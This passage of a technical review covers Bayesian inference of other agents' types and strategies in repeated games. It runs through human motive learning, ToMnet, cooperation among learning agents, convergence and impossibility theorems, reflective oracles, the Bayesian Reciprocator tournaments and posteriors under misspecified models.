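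*Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games* (Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou, 2018) applies a related idea to complete behavioural rules. It represents a strategy as a small machine with internal states. Each state has an action, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. There are infinitely many possible machines, and the prior favours those that reuse a few states, while allowing more if the data require them.

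The paper illustrates this with research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Earlier researchers fitted a fixed list of strategies to people's choices and found that tit-for-tat and unconditional defection accounted for more than 80% of play. Later work showed that "semi-grim", a partly forgiving strategy no more complex than tit-for-tat, explained the data better. The earlier analysis could not have found it because semi-grim was not on the list.

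In simulations, the nonparametric model recovered four known strategies that were not specified in advance, and it needed less data for the simpler ones. It favoured simple machines when data were very scarce, then gave weight to more complex ones as data accumulated, before settling on the right number of states. But when the researchers corrupted 20% of the observations, the model added unnecessary states to fit the noise.

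This makes its findings about people harder to interpret. In 41 pairs who played at least 10 rounds, the model found many strategies that researchers had not studied before, particularly ones with more than two states. For one pair who played 23 rounds, it put most of the probability on machines with three or more states. People may well use such strategies, but some of the extra states could come from fitting careless choices. The model also analyzes each player separately, so it can discover a new strategy but doesn't learn how common that strategy is.

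Other methods discover types differently. The agent in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) checks whether its opponent is using an unfamiliar strategy and, if so, learns a new policy for responding to it. In *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, Lau, Gershman and Cikara use Bayes' rule to compare ways of grouping agents by how often they make the same choices. With such a model, the modeler doesn't need to specify beforehand what the members of a group have in common.

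### What people expect of others' motives

People also seem to approach strangers with a prior over their motives. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* (2021) describes experiments by Jeroen van Baar and colleagues in which participants predicted another player's choices. The player faced a different game each time, so expecting them to repeat their last choice did not work well.

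In these games, two players each share or keep. Both get 10 if they share and 5 if they keep. If only one shares, that player gets S and the other gets T, and these two amounts vary. A greedy player chooses the action with the highest possible payoff, while a risk-averse player chooses the one whose worst payoff is higher. Here are two examples:

| Game | S | T | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
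|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 | 8 | share | keep |
| Snowdrift | 7 | 12 | keep | share |

Each player's behaviour changes between the games although the motive stays the same. Participants learned these motives well enough to predict choices in games they had not seen. They then applied what they had learned to a different game, where they played an employer who could pay to check whether an employee was working. They inspected employees they had judged greedy more often than those they had judged risk-averse.

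The clearest evidence of a prior comes from a follow-up with 127 people aged 10 to 20, *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior* (Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues, 2026). Participants predicted greedy and risk-averse players and two artificial players who did exactly the opposite. A reversed pattern is just as regular as the original, so someone without expectations should learn both equally well. Participants predicted the human motives with 74.5% accuracy but the artificial ones with only 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so their expectations evidently misled them about the artificial players. The scores don't show whether participants thought the reversed motives very unlikely or never considered them.

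The researchers then fitted models of learning to each participant's predictions. The models included up to four motives, but most participants' best-fitting model included only some of them. The percentages below are the shares of participants whose best-fitting model included each motive. "Expected value" means choosing the action with the higher average payoff if the other player is equally likely to share or keep.

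| Motive | Adults in the earlier study | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | 87% | 45% |
| Cooperativeness | 51% | 24% |
| Expected value | 31% | 64% |
| Risk aversion | 21% | 49% |

Older adolescents were more likely to consider more than one motive, and considering risk aversion became more common between early and mid-adolescence. We would expect this if people learn their prior from the people they meet, but general improvements in reasoning could also produce it. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. The adults also saw the games in a different format, so the differences between the two columns may not all be due to age.

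Vigil-Escalera and colleagues suggest that repeated exploitation could make a young person expect greed, much as six Selfish partners led Bob to expect it. They found no link between exposure to violence or aggression and the number of motives a participant considered. This tests the idea only indirectly, because someone with bad experiences could consider just as many motives but give greed more weight. The players' choices also didn't affect the participants watching them, and the researchers think experience might matter more when people's own outcomes are at stake.

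An agent can also base its prior about others on its own type. In the adult study, risk-averse participants were more likely to attribute risk aversion to others, but the adolescents showed no significant effect of this kind. The adult result resembles the Reciprocator's high prior on its own type.

### Priors absorbed in training

A neural network can learn a prior without storing a list of types or any counts. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents in small grid worlds would do next. For each agent, it compressed some past behaviour into a short list of numbers and used them to predict the agent's behaviour in a new grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the network's trained weights, which are the same for every agent, to a prior, and its numbers for a particular agent to a posterior.

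Their simplest experiment lets us check the comparison. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution with the same count for every action. With a count of 0.01, almost every agent has one action that it nearly always takes. With a count of 3, agents vary their actions much more. After seeing an agent go left once, a Bayesian who knows the count would predict that it will go left again with probability:

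(count + 1) ÷ (5 × count + 1)

This is 0.96 for the predictable population and 0.25 for the variable one. Networks trained on 1,000 agents from one population learned to approximate these values, and they predicted new agents from that population better than agents from the other. The same observation led to different predictions because the networks had trained on different populations.

The researchers also trained a network on both populations together. It learned to infer which population an agent came from, as a hierarchical Bayesian model would. For example, the evidence favours the variable population by about 20 to 1 if an agent goes left and then up, and the predictable population by about 4 to 1 if it goes left twice.

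In another experiment, ToMnet separated agents that could see but had no memory into two types that its designers had not known about. The researchers then discovered that one type explored by following the left-hand wall and the other the right-hand wall. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams, using a single network to predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different types of observer.

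### Cooperation from a mixed training pool

ToMnet only observes other agents, but in a more recent experiment the agents also had to act on what they inferred, and their training population determined whether they cooperated. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, while a player who defects changes neither score. Each agent tried to maximise only its own score.

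Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1. The learning agents did not know which kind of opponent they had and had to infer it from the moves.

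Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network to make rewarding actions more likely. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict whole games, including the agent's own moves. To choose an action, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher scores. PPI agents first learned from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

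With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways:

| Training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed pool, opponent's identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool, opponent's identity given | Defection |
| Only another learning agent | Defection |

In the runs with identity given, the researchers told the agent a fixed opponent's exact probabilities at the start, or signalled that the opponent was another learner. When they trained PPI agents without fixed strategies, they also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so those agents' collapse into defection doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. The A2C agents had no such initial training and also collapsed into defection, so the pool is the more likely explanation.

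The pool acts as a prior because an agent gets its highest average score over the pool by behaving as if it started with the pool's frequencies and updated them with Bayes' rule. Before the first move, the opponent is equally likely to be a learner or a random fixed strategy. For a fixed strategy, each unknown probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is a Dirichlet prior with counts of 1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If such an opponent has cooperated after all three rounds of mutual cooperation so far, the ideal estimate of the probability that it will do so again is 4/5. Training rewards predictions and actions that come close to this calculation, although it isn't programmed into the network.

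Unlike Bob's prior, this one partly changes during training. The random strategies keep the same distribution, but the other agents change as they learn. In the uniform half of the prior, only about 1 strategy in 100,000 has all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's, so an agent will seldom practise against anything very close to tit-for-tat. After training, agents may also meet opponents unlike any in the pool.

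### Why adapting agents are open to extortion

An agent scores well against the fixed strategies by working out its opponent's rule and switching to the best response, but this ability also makes it exploitable. Suppose Bob cooperates 60% of the time after Alice cooperates and never after she defects. Each time Alice cooperates, she loses 1 point and gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round, so her best response is to cooperate every time. She then earns about 0.2 points per round and Bob earns about 1.4, whereas steady mutual cooperation would give them 1 each. If Alice always defected, Bob's rule would gain him nothing.

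Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation and take a larger share of the points. Finally, they trained two of these extortionate agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

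The example with Bob and Alice shows how two extortionists can end up cooperating. If Alice holds Bob to the same rule, his best response is also to cooperate every time. As long as both adapt to this pressure, both cooperate more. If they stuck to their rules instead, each would cooperate only 60% as often as the other just had, and cooperation would die out.

This also explains why giving the agents more information made them defect. An agent that already knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to infer it from the opponent's moves, so it never learns to adapt in a way that others could exploit. Two selfish learners that can't influence each other settle on defection. Uncertainty about the opponent's type was therefore part of what made cooperation possible in the mixed pool.

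Partway through training, the agents often defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate. Unlike a Reciprocator, they gave no weight to anyone else's payoff. They cooperated only when doing so influenced the other player.

The main result held across 10 training runs and two quite different algorithms, which is good evidence that it holds for this game. The evidence for the explanation is stronger for PPI than for A2C. When Weis and colleagues paired two extortionate A2C agents, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. The researchers also suggest that training large language models on varied tasks could lead to cooperation in the same way, but this remains a hypothesis because they tested only small networks in a game with two actions.

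## When the model set contains the true types

If Alice's real type is on Bob's list of possible types and never changes, his predictions of her behaviour will eventually become accurate. He may still never find out which type she is, and accurate predictions don't ensure good payoffs. Her real type is also hard to include when she is learning about Bob, because his list then has to contain an agent that reasons about agents like him.

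### Why predictions become correct

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever and start with beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the players' true strategies, Bayesian updating leads to accurate predictions in the long run. The simplest way to meet this condition is to give the true strategy a positive prior probability, however small, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". The full condition is a little weaker and requires only that a player not assign probability zero to any event that has positive probability under the true strategies, including events that concern the whole infinite future.

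A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Suppose Bob gives Alice's true type a prior of w. His forecast averages over all the types on his list, so for any sequence of moves:

P(sequence, by Bob's forecast) ≥ w × P(sequence, given Alice's true type)

The ratio between the two probabilities therefore never exceeds 1/w, however long the game lasts. Measured in logarithms, Bob's total expected loss of accuracy, compared with someone who knew Alice's type from the start, is at most ln(1/w) nats. Sizeable errors must become rare, because the total would exceed this limit if he kept making them forever.

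With a prior of 1/4, the limit is 1.39 nats. In a game with two actions, Bob's forecast will then be off by more than 0.1 in at most 69 rounds on average, even if the game never ends. The figure rises to 460 rounds with a prior of 1/10,000, and there is no limit with a prior of zero.

Kalai and Lehrer also proved that if every player meets the condition, knows its own payoffs and maximises its expected total, the players will eventually behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on a player's list cooperates until a set round, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. The list has one such strategy for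 each possible round, and one that never defects first.

Whatever each player believes about when the other will defect, their best response is to choose a round of their own to start defecting. Each player's strategy is therefore on the other's list. Suppose their priors lead Bob to plan to defect from round 6 and Alice from round 10. Bob defects in round 6, and from round 7 they both defect forever and predict each other perfectly. With patience and more trusting priors, they could have cooperated forever and predicted each other just as accurately.

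### Correct predictions about an unknown type

Albrecht and colleagues extended the convergence result to HBA, the algorithm that updates beliefs over types and plans against them. They handle environments that change over time by treating the environment as an extra player whose moves are the changes. The other agents don't have to be rational or Bayesian, as long as each has a fixed type to which HBA gives a positive prior.

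In one of their examples, Bob can predict Alice correctly without ever knowing her type. She has one of two types, and both cooperate after Bob cooperates. After he defects, the first type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. Suppose the two types start with equal priors, Bob defects once, and Alice defects from then on. Her first defection makes the second type five times as likely as the first, so the second type's probability rises to 0.83. It stays there because both types would now defect forever.

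Bob doesn't need to know more to predict the rest of this game. But if he and Alice played a new game in which she started afresh, the risk of defecting would depend on her type, and he would still be unsure which type she was.

### Types that change

The guarantee also requires Alice to keep the same type throughout. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and a fair coin decides her type before every round. Once she has played both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to one of them. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, which leaves Bob's posterior undefined.

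Allowing for slips avoids the division by zero but leaves Bob's beliefs badly wrong. If he assumes she slips 5% of the time, every A multiplies the odds by 19 and every B divides them by 19, so his belief depends only on the difference between the number of As and Bs. After 100 rounds, the two counts differ 92% of the time. Bob is then at least 99.7% sure of one type, and he expects its action with a probability of about 0.95 when the true probability is 0.5.

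Albrecht and colleagues propose a "sum posterior" for agents that switch types. The likelihood of a history is usually the product of the probabilities that a type gave to each action. The sum posterior adds these probabilities instead. In the coin example, each type gains 1 in every round when Alice plays its action and 0 otherwise, so Bob's beliefs correctly settle on one half for each type.

However, the sum posterior can fail when Alice's type is fixed. Suppose she always plays A, and Bob's list also contains a type that tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Each round adds 1 to the true type's sum and 0.5 to the coin-tossing type's. With equal priors, Bob's beliefs are 2/3 and 1/3 after the first round and never change, although the correct beliefs are 1 and 0. With the usual product posterior, his belief in the true type would be 0.67 after one round, 0.89 after three and 0.999 after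 ten.

The sum posterior converges to the true frequencies if, in the long run, the types stop randomising and no two of them ever choose the same action. Albrecht and colleagues advise designers to avoid heavily overlapping types anyway, because near-duplicates waste computing time. This advice is hard to follow with utility functions, because a Reciprocator and an Altruist both give to a partner they trust, and slips make every action possible for every type. If Alice were a Reciprocator who always meant to give in the Give-Keep game, a Bob with the sum posterior would keep assigning a probability of about 3% to her being Selfish, however long he watched.

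The sum posterior also has a problem when two agents' types depend on each other. Suppose Alice and Carol switch between the same two types but never have the same one at the same time. The sum posterior treats their types separately, so it gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations, two of which never occur. Albrecht and colleagues' "correlated posterior" tracks combinations of types and gets this right, under the same conditions as the sum posterior. But with five other agents and ten types each, it has to track 100,000 probabilities instead of 50.

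A designer who suspects that Alice switches types can also keep the usual posterior and add a switching rule to the list of types. "Tosses a coin before every round to choose between A and B" is a single, fixed behavioural rule, so the original guarantee applies if that rule has a positive prior. The designer then has to guess how Alice switches, which may be harder than guessing which types she switches between.

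### When every player is learning

The examples so far involve types that someone could write down in advance. But if Alice and Bob are both Bayesians who play the best response to their beliefs, each one's strategy depends on their list of strategies the other might use. Alice's list has to contain Bob's strategy, which depends on his list, which has to contain her strategy.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) uses matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Each player shows heads or tails, and Bob wins if the coins match while Alice wins if they differ. Suppose each player's list contains three strategies: always heads, always tails, and tossing the coin. If each strategy has a positive prior, a player can learn to predict an opponent who uses any of the three. But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a best response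 has to use what the player learns.

Suppose the priors are equal and both players happen to open with heads. Bob thinks that Alice probably always plays heads, so he plays heads again. Alice thinks the same about him, so she plays tails. Bob has now seen her play both, so he concludes that she is tossing her coin. He believes his choice makes no difference and continues with heads. Alice plays tails in every later round and wins each time. Bob keeps predicting that she will play heads with probability 0.5, when the true probability is zero.

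Lengthening the list doesn't solve the problem, because a player that can learn to predict more strategies needs a more complicated strategy to take advantage of them. Nachbar proves this for lists that meet certain conditions of neutrality. For example, the list must not depend on the payoffs, it must include trivial variations of its own strategies, and it must not consist only of strategies that randomise. For such a list, the players cannot both learn to predict every strategy on it and find a best response on it. This is true in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes however much the players care about the future, and in other games if they are impatient enough. The theorem doesn't cover games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which one action is always at least as good as the others.

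A set of all possible strategies would contain the best response, but no forecasting method could learn to predict every strategy in it, because for any method there is a strategy that computes the forecast and does the opposite.

Nachbar claims only that open-minded beliefs are not enough to make learning succeed. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result to a larger class of games. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

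Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion for players who don't know each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If the players' tastes are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so each player chooses heads or tails for certain in every round. If both predicted well, each would know roughly what the other was about to do. The player who was about to lose would then switch, making the other's prediction wrong. So in almost every round, at least one of them predicts badly. Foster and Young prove that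 this happens in some games whatever the players' priors and learning methods, even if they plan ahead.

The argument assumes that players always take the better action, however small its advantage. It doesn't apply to softmax agents, because they randomise whenever two actions are nearly equal. Even with perfectly rational players, an outside observer might see heads and tails come up in the equilibrium proportions over many rounds, although the players themselves can't predict the next move.

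### Lists that include the agents using them

Wyeth and colleagues construct a list that does contain the best responses to beliefs about it. They use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that every player can consult about the behaviour of any program, including programs that consult the device. A player can ask whether a program will choose action A with a probability above p. The device answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

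Letting the device answer at random prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the device about whether the program itself is more likely than not to play A, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite answer would always be wrong. If the device answers yes half the time, the program plays A half the time, and the device's answers are consistent with the rule.

Programs that can consult this device can carry out every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs spread over everything such programs can do. Bayesian players with these beliefs therefore have a grain of truth about each other, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a repeated game with computable payoffs, these players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The construction avoids Nachbar's problem because some of its best responses randomise, and the list may not include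 deterministic versions of them.

The construction doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result either. Their result covers almost all payoffs in a continuous range, while the construction covers payoffs that a program can compute, and a random draw from that range has zero probability of being computable.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published the first version of this construction in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of those three, it focused on players who don't know the game and use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true. It did not fully formulate or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original question. The 2025 version does, and also shows that players who use Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even if they have to learn the rules as they play.

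These results have limited practical value. A computer can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. All the players must also consult the same oracle, which requires a lot of coordination between agents that are supposed to be strangers.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that also have to predict themselves. Each agent's list contains every computable "universe", a description of the agent and everything around it, including other agents. Simpler universes have higher priors. Since a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, this prior favours the hypothesis that others resemble oneself. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.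 In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to cooperate if it cooperates, even though it doesn't care about the copy's payoff.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium that takes these similarities into account. They describe the Bayesian Reciprocator as a related approach that judges similarity only by whether the other agent has the same utility function.

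The Reciprocator is a much simpler example of a learning agent with its own type on its list. It maximises a fixed utility function in the current game rather than looking for the best response to a repeated game, so it needs no oracle. Its choice therefore follows from its prior and what it has seen, and another Reciprocator with the same prior and history can calculate it.

### The Game Generator

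Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted to test their agent in situations that never repeat exactly, so they wrote a program called the Game Generator. It creates each new decision as follows:

1. Select two or three players, with equal probability, one of whom will decide. (The experiments on learning within a generation always use two.)
2. Draw the number of kinds of gift from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.
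3. For each kind, draw a cost c from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and a benefit b from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. The deciding player can pay c to give c + b to any one of the others.
4. Add the option of doing nothing.

In one example from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a player can give 4 points to either of two others without losing any of its own, so it only has to decide whom to favour. The options are unlabelled and come in random order, so a rule such as tit-for-tat cannot play. The contestants are therefore Reciprocators, Selfish players and Altruists.

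The researchers measured success with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size, here 10 players. At each step, a randomly chosen player copies the type of a player in the population, favoring those with high payoffs. With probability 0.001, it switches to a random type instead. Selection depends only on the points players earn, so the value Reciprocators place on points they give to others does not count toward their success.

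Three types can make up a population of 10 in 66 different ways. For each mix, the researchers averaged the payoffs over 200 simulations. They used these averages to calculate how often each type would be present in the long run. They report long-run shares instead of a single winner because a type can spread by chance even if it earns no more than the others, which can then make it possible for a third type to spread.

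A simplified example shows why the length of the game matters. Suppose a population contains only Reciprocators and Selfish players, nobody slips, and every pair plays the Give-Keep game with a random player going first. When two Reciprocators meet, each earns 2 points for every turn it has. A Reciprocator who meets a Selfish player loses 1 point if it goes first and nothing otherwise. This is because it stops giving once it has seen the other player keep. The table shows each player's total from its nine partners.

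| Reciprocators among 10 players | Selfish player's total | Reciprocator's total, 1 turn each | Reciprocator's total, 3 turns each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 41 |

A lone Reciprocator always does worse than the Selfish players around it. It takes three Reciprocators to do better than the Selfish players when each player has three turns, and eight when each has one.

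### How much repetition and noise the Reciprocator can handle

In the first set of evolutionary runs, only the players involved in an interaction could see it, and players took an unintended action 2.5% of the time. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair interacted fewer than three times, and Reciprocators were the most common when pairs interacted three or more times. With nine interactions per pair, Reciprocators outcompeted Selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3. The population's average payoff was also high where Reciprocators were common, so they were succeeding by cooperating and not just by avoiding exploitation.

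In the second set, no two players met more than once, so nobody could return a favour directly. The researchers varied the probability that everyone could see an interaction. When few interactions were public, Selfish players won. As more became public, Reciprocators took over and payoffs rose sharply. The Reciprocator's formula needed no changes, since Bayes' rule applies equally to evidence from Bob's own interactions and from other people's.

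| Setting | When Reciprocators are the most common type |
|---|---|
| Private, repeated, 2.5% action errors | At least 3 interactions per pair |
| Private, 9 interactions per pair | Action errors below 0.3 |
| Pairs meet only once | Enough interactions are public, and more are needed as action errors increase; cooperation can survive error rates above 0.20 |
| Pairs meet only once, all interactions public | Observation errors below 0.075 |

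Repetition and visibility can partly replace each other. When the researchers varied both, they found a roughly linear relationship between the two.

They also tracked beliefs within a generation, averaging the results of 1,000 trials. Over 20 private interactions, a Reciprocator's beliefs moved towards its partner's true type in every case, but slowly when it had to tell an Altruist from another Reciprocator. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that the Reciprocator's predictions will improve. The Reciprocator also learned the types because the games varied, and types that behave alike in one game behave differently in another.

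In a public population of four Reciprocators, three Selfish players and three Altruists, Reciprocators recognised Altruists faster. Suppose Alice gives to Carol, who everyone already knows is Selfish. A Reciprocator would do this only by mistake, so if players make mistakes 5% of the time, the gift raises Bob's probability that Alice is an Altruist from 0.25 to 0.86.

### The prisoner's dilemma contests

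Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also ran tournaments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare their agent with seven well-known fixed rules. The table lists each rule's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only this player cooperated | Only the opponent cooperated | Neither cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
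| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extortion | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first and last rules open with defection and the others with cooperation. Extortion is designed to encourage the other player to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortionist ends up cooperating 70% of the time, earning 2.3 points per round while its partner earns 1.1.

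The populations had 100 players. Mutations were so rare that each new type either died out or took over before the next one appeared. The researchers ran one version in which both players moved at once and another in which they took turns, because different rules do well in each.

Without the Reciprocator, always defecting was the most common strategy except where errors were rare and games were long, or where cooperation brought large benefits. In those conditions, win-stay, lose-shift did best with simultaneous moves and Forgiver did best with alternating ones. Once added, the Reciprocator became the most common type for nearly all combinations of settings, with both simultaneous and alternating moves. It also made cooperation possible with shorter games, more errors and smaller benefits. Always defecting still won when games were very short or conditions were otherwise too unfavourable.

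Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down completely once the error rate passed 0.1, while the Reciprocator could still win at two to three times that rate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute this difference to how the Reciprocator weighs evidence. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with a fixed probability, regardless of history, and win-stay, lose-shift cooperates half the time with a player who always defects. A Reciprocator readily forgives a partner it trusts but hardly ever forgives one it suspects. The results were similar when the competitors included every deterministic rule based on only the previous round.

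### What the results owe to a complete list

In every tournament, the Reciprocator's prior covers exactly the types that take part. In the contests with seven rules, it assigns probability 0.5 to the Reciprocator's own type and 1/14 to each rule. The researchers also report that the Reciprocator beats a player who tries to keep cumulative payoffs equal, but the prior included that player's type too. The main text describes no tournament in which a competitor's type was missing from the prior.

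The simulations therefore show how well an agent can do if it knows every kind of partner it might meet and only has to work out which kind it has. This is still a substantial result, because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns the long run. It does not imply that three interactions would be enough, or that an agent could learn fast enough to make up for its early losses to Selfish players. In the simulations, three interactions were enough and the agent did make up for those losses, even with errors that would defeat simpler rules.

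The tournament results are weaker evidence that inference beats fixed rules in general, because the competitors did not have the same information. The Reciprocator had an exact description of each rival, knew the error rate and shared a prior with others of its kind. Win-stay, lose-shift had only four numbers and an opening move. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the same version of their agent won with both simultaneous and alternating moves, whereas the fixed rules had been designed by hand for the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's utility function stayed the same, but the researchers fitted its list of possible rivals to each tournament.

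Which rules are on the list also affects when cooperation can start. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and brings the other player 1.5, so a Reciprocator cooperates only if its belief that it faces another one is above 0.67. With a prior of 0.5, two Reciprocators both defect in the first round of a simultaneous game. By the published equations, and ignoring slips, each then rules out the five rules that open with cooperation, which leaves only extortion and constant defection as alternatives. Each player's belief rises to 0.78, and both start cooperating. If five of the seven rules, rather than two, opened with defection, the belief would rise only to 0.58 and both would continue to defect.

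Identifying its partner more accurately doesn't always help the Reciprocator either. While it and a tit-for-tat player are cooperating, it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from its own type, and both continue to do well. If it learned from slips which rule its partner was following, it would stop valuing the partner's payoff and defect, and tit-for-tat would defect in return. Its success in the tournaments depends mostly on cooperating with its own type and refusing to help players who defect.

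The tests with observation errors come closest to showing what happens when the Reciprocator's assumptions are wrong. The Reciprocator allows for action errors in its likelihoods but assumes that everyone saw the same action. Cooperation survived action error rates above 0.20 when pairs met only once and enough interactions were public. But when all interactions were public and players sometimes misperceived them, Selfish players took over at an error rate of 0.075. This suggests that some of the Reciprocator's tolerance for noise comes from modeling the noise correctly, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong assumption, because misperceptions leave players with different histories and so may be harder for any agent to handle.

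## When the true type is missing from the model set

If Alice's type isn't on Bob's list, he usually still becomes confident that she is one of the types on it. More evidence makes him surer, but it doesn't necessarily improve his predictions and can make them worse. His wrong belief does no harm if it happens to lead him to the right actions. Otherwise he may repeat the same mistake for as long as they play.

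### Beliefs settle on the closest type

Suppose Bob considers two possible types for Alice, one that cooperates 95% of the time and one that cooperates 5% of the time, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Alice actually cooperates 60% of the time. Each cooperation multiplies Bob's odds in favour of the first type by 19, and each defection divides them by 19. On average, each observation adds 0.6 × ln 19 − 0.4 × ln 19 ≈ 0.59 nats to the log odds in favour of the first type.

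| Observations, with a typical split | Odds for the 95% type | Bob's forecast that Alice will cooperate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 10 points too low |
| 3 cooperations, 2 defections | 19 to 1 | 0.91 | 31 points too high |
| 6 cooperations, 4 defections | 361 to 1 | 0.95 | 35 points too high |

Errors like this can lead to large losses. If Bob can join a project that gains him 1 point when Alice cooperates and loses him 3 when she defects, he expects to gain 0.80 points per round but loses 0.60 on average. He notices the losses, but neither of the types he considers for Alice explains them, so he attributes them to bad luck and keeps joining.

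The type that wins is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the predictive accuracy, in nats per observation, that an observer loses on average by using the type's probabilities instead of the real ones:

divergence = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) ÷ P(a | type)]

The sum is over the possible actions a, and P(a) is the real probability of each. The divergence is 0.56 for the 95% type and 1.14 for the 5% type, and the difference is the 0.59 nats per observation.

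Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the true source of the data and on which hypotheses have a positive prior. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with linking this set to the smallest divergence from the true source. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) points out that a posterior cannot reach a truth outside the model.

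Changing the prior on the two listed types doesn't help Bob for long. If he starts out 99.9% sure that Alice is the 5% type, about 12 observations will typically bring him to even odds, and then his beliefs move towards the 95% type as before. A prior of 0.61 on the 95% type makes his first forecast exactly right, at 0.60, but after one observation the forecast jumps to 0.92 or drops to 0.12, depending on what Alice did.

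The type with the smallest divergence from an agent's true behavior may not be the closest in percentage points. Suppose Alice cooperates 95% of the time and Bob's types are "always cooperates" and "tosses a coin". The first is off by 5 points and the second by 45, but the first has infinite divergence because it gives defection zero probability. Once Alice defects, Bob becomes certain that she is tossing a coin. Designers can avoid this by giving every type a small probability of every action.

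Berk's set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. Something similar happened to the Bob who watched Alice switch types on a coin toss. His beliefs kept swinging between his two types because both were equally far from the truth.

### When Bob's own moves determine which type is closest

Berk's theorem concerns an observer who only watches, but Bob's actions affect what he sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to learners who act. Their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth given the mix of actions they have taken so far. Earlier work had shown this only for learners whose behaviour converges.

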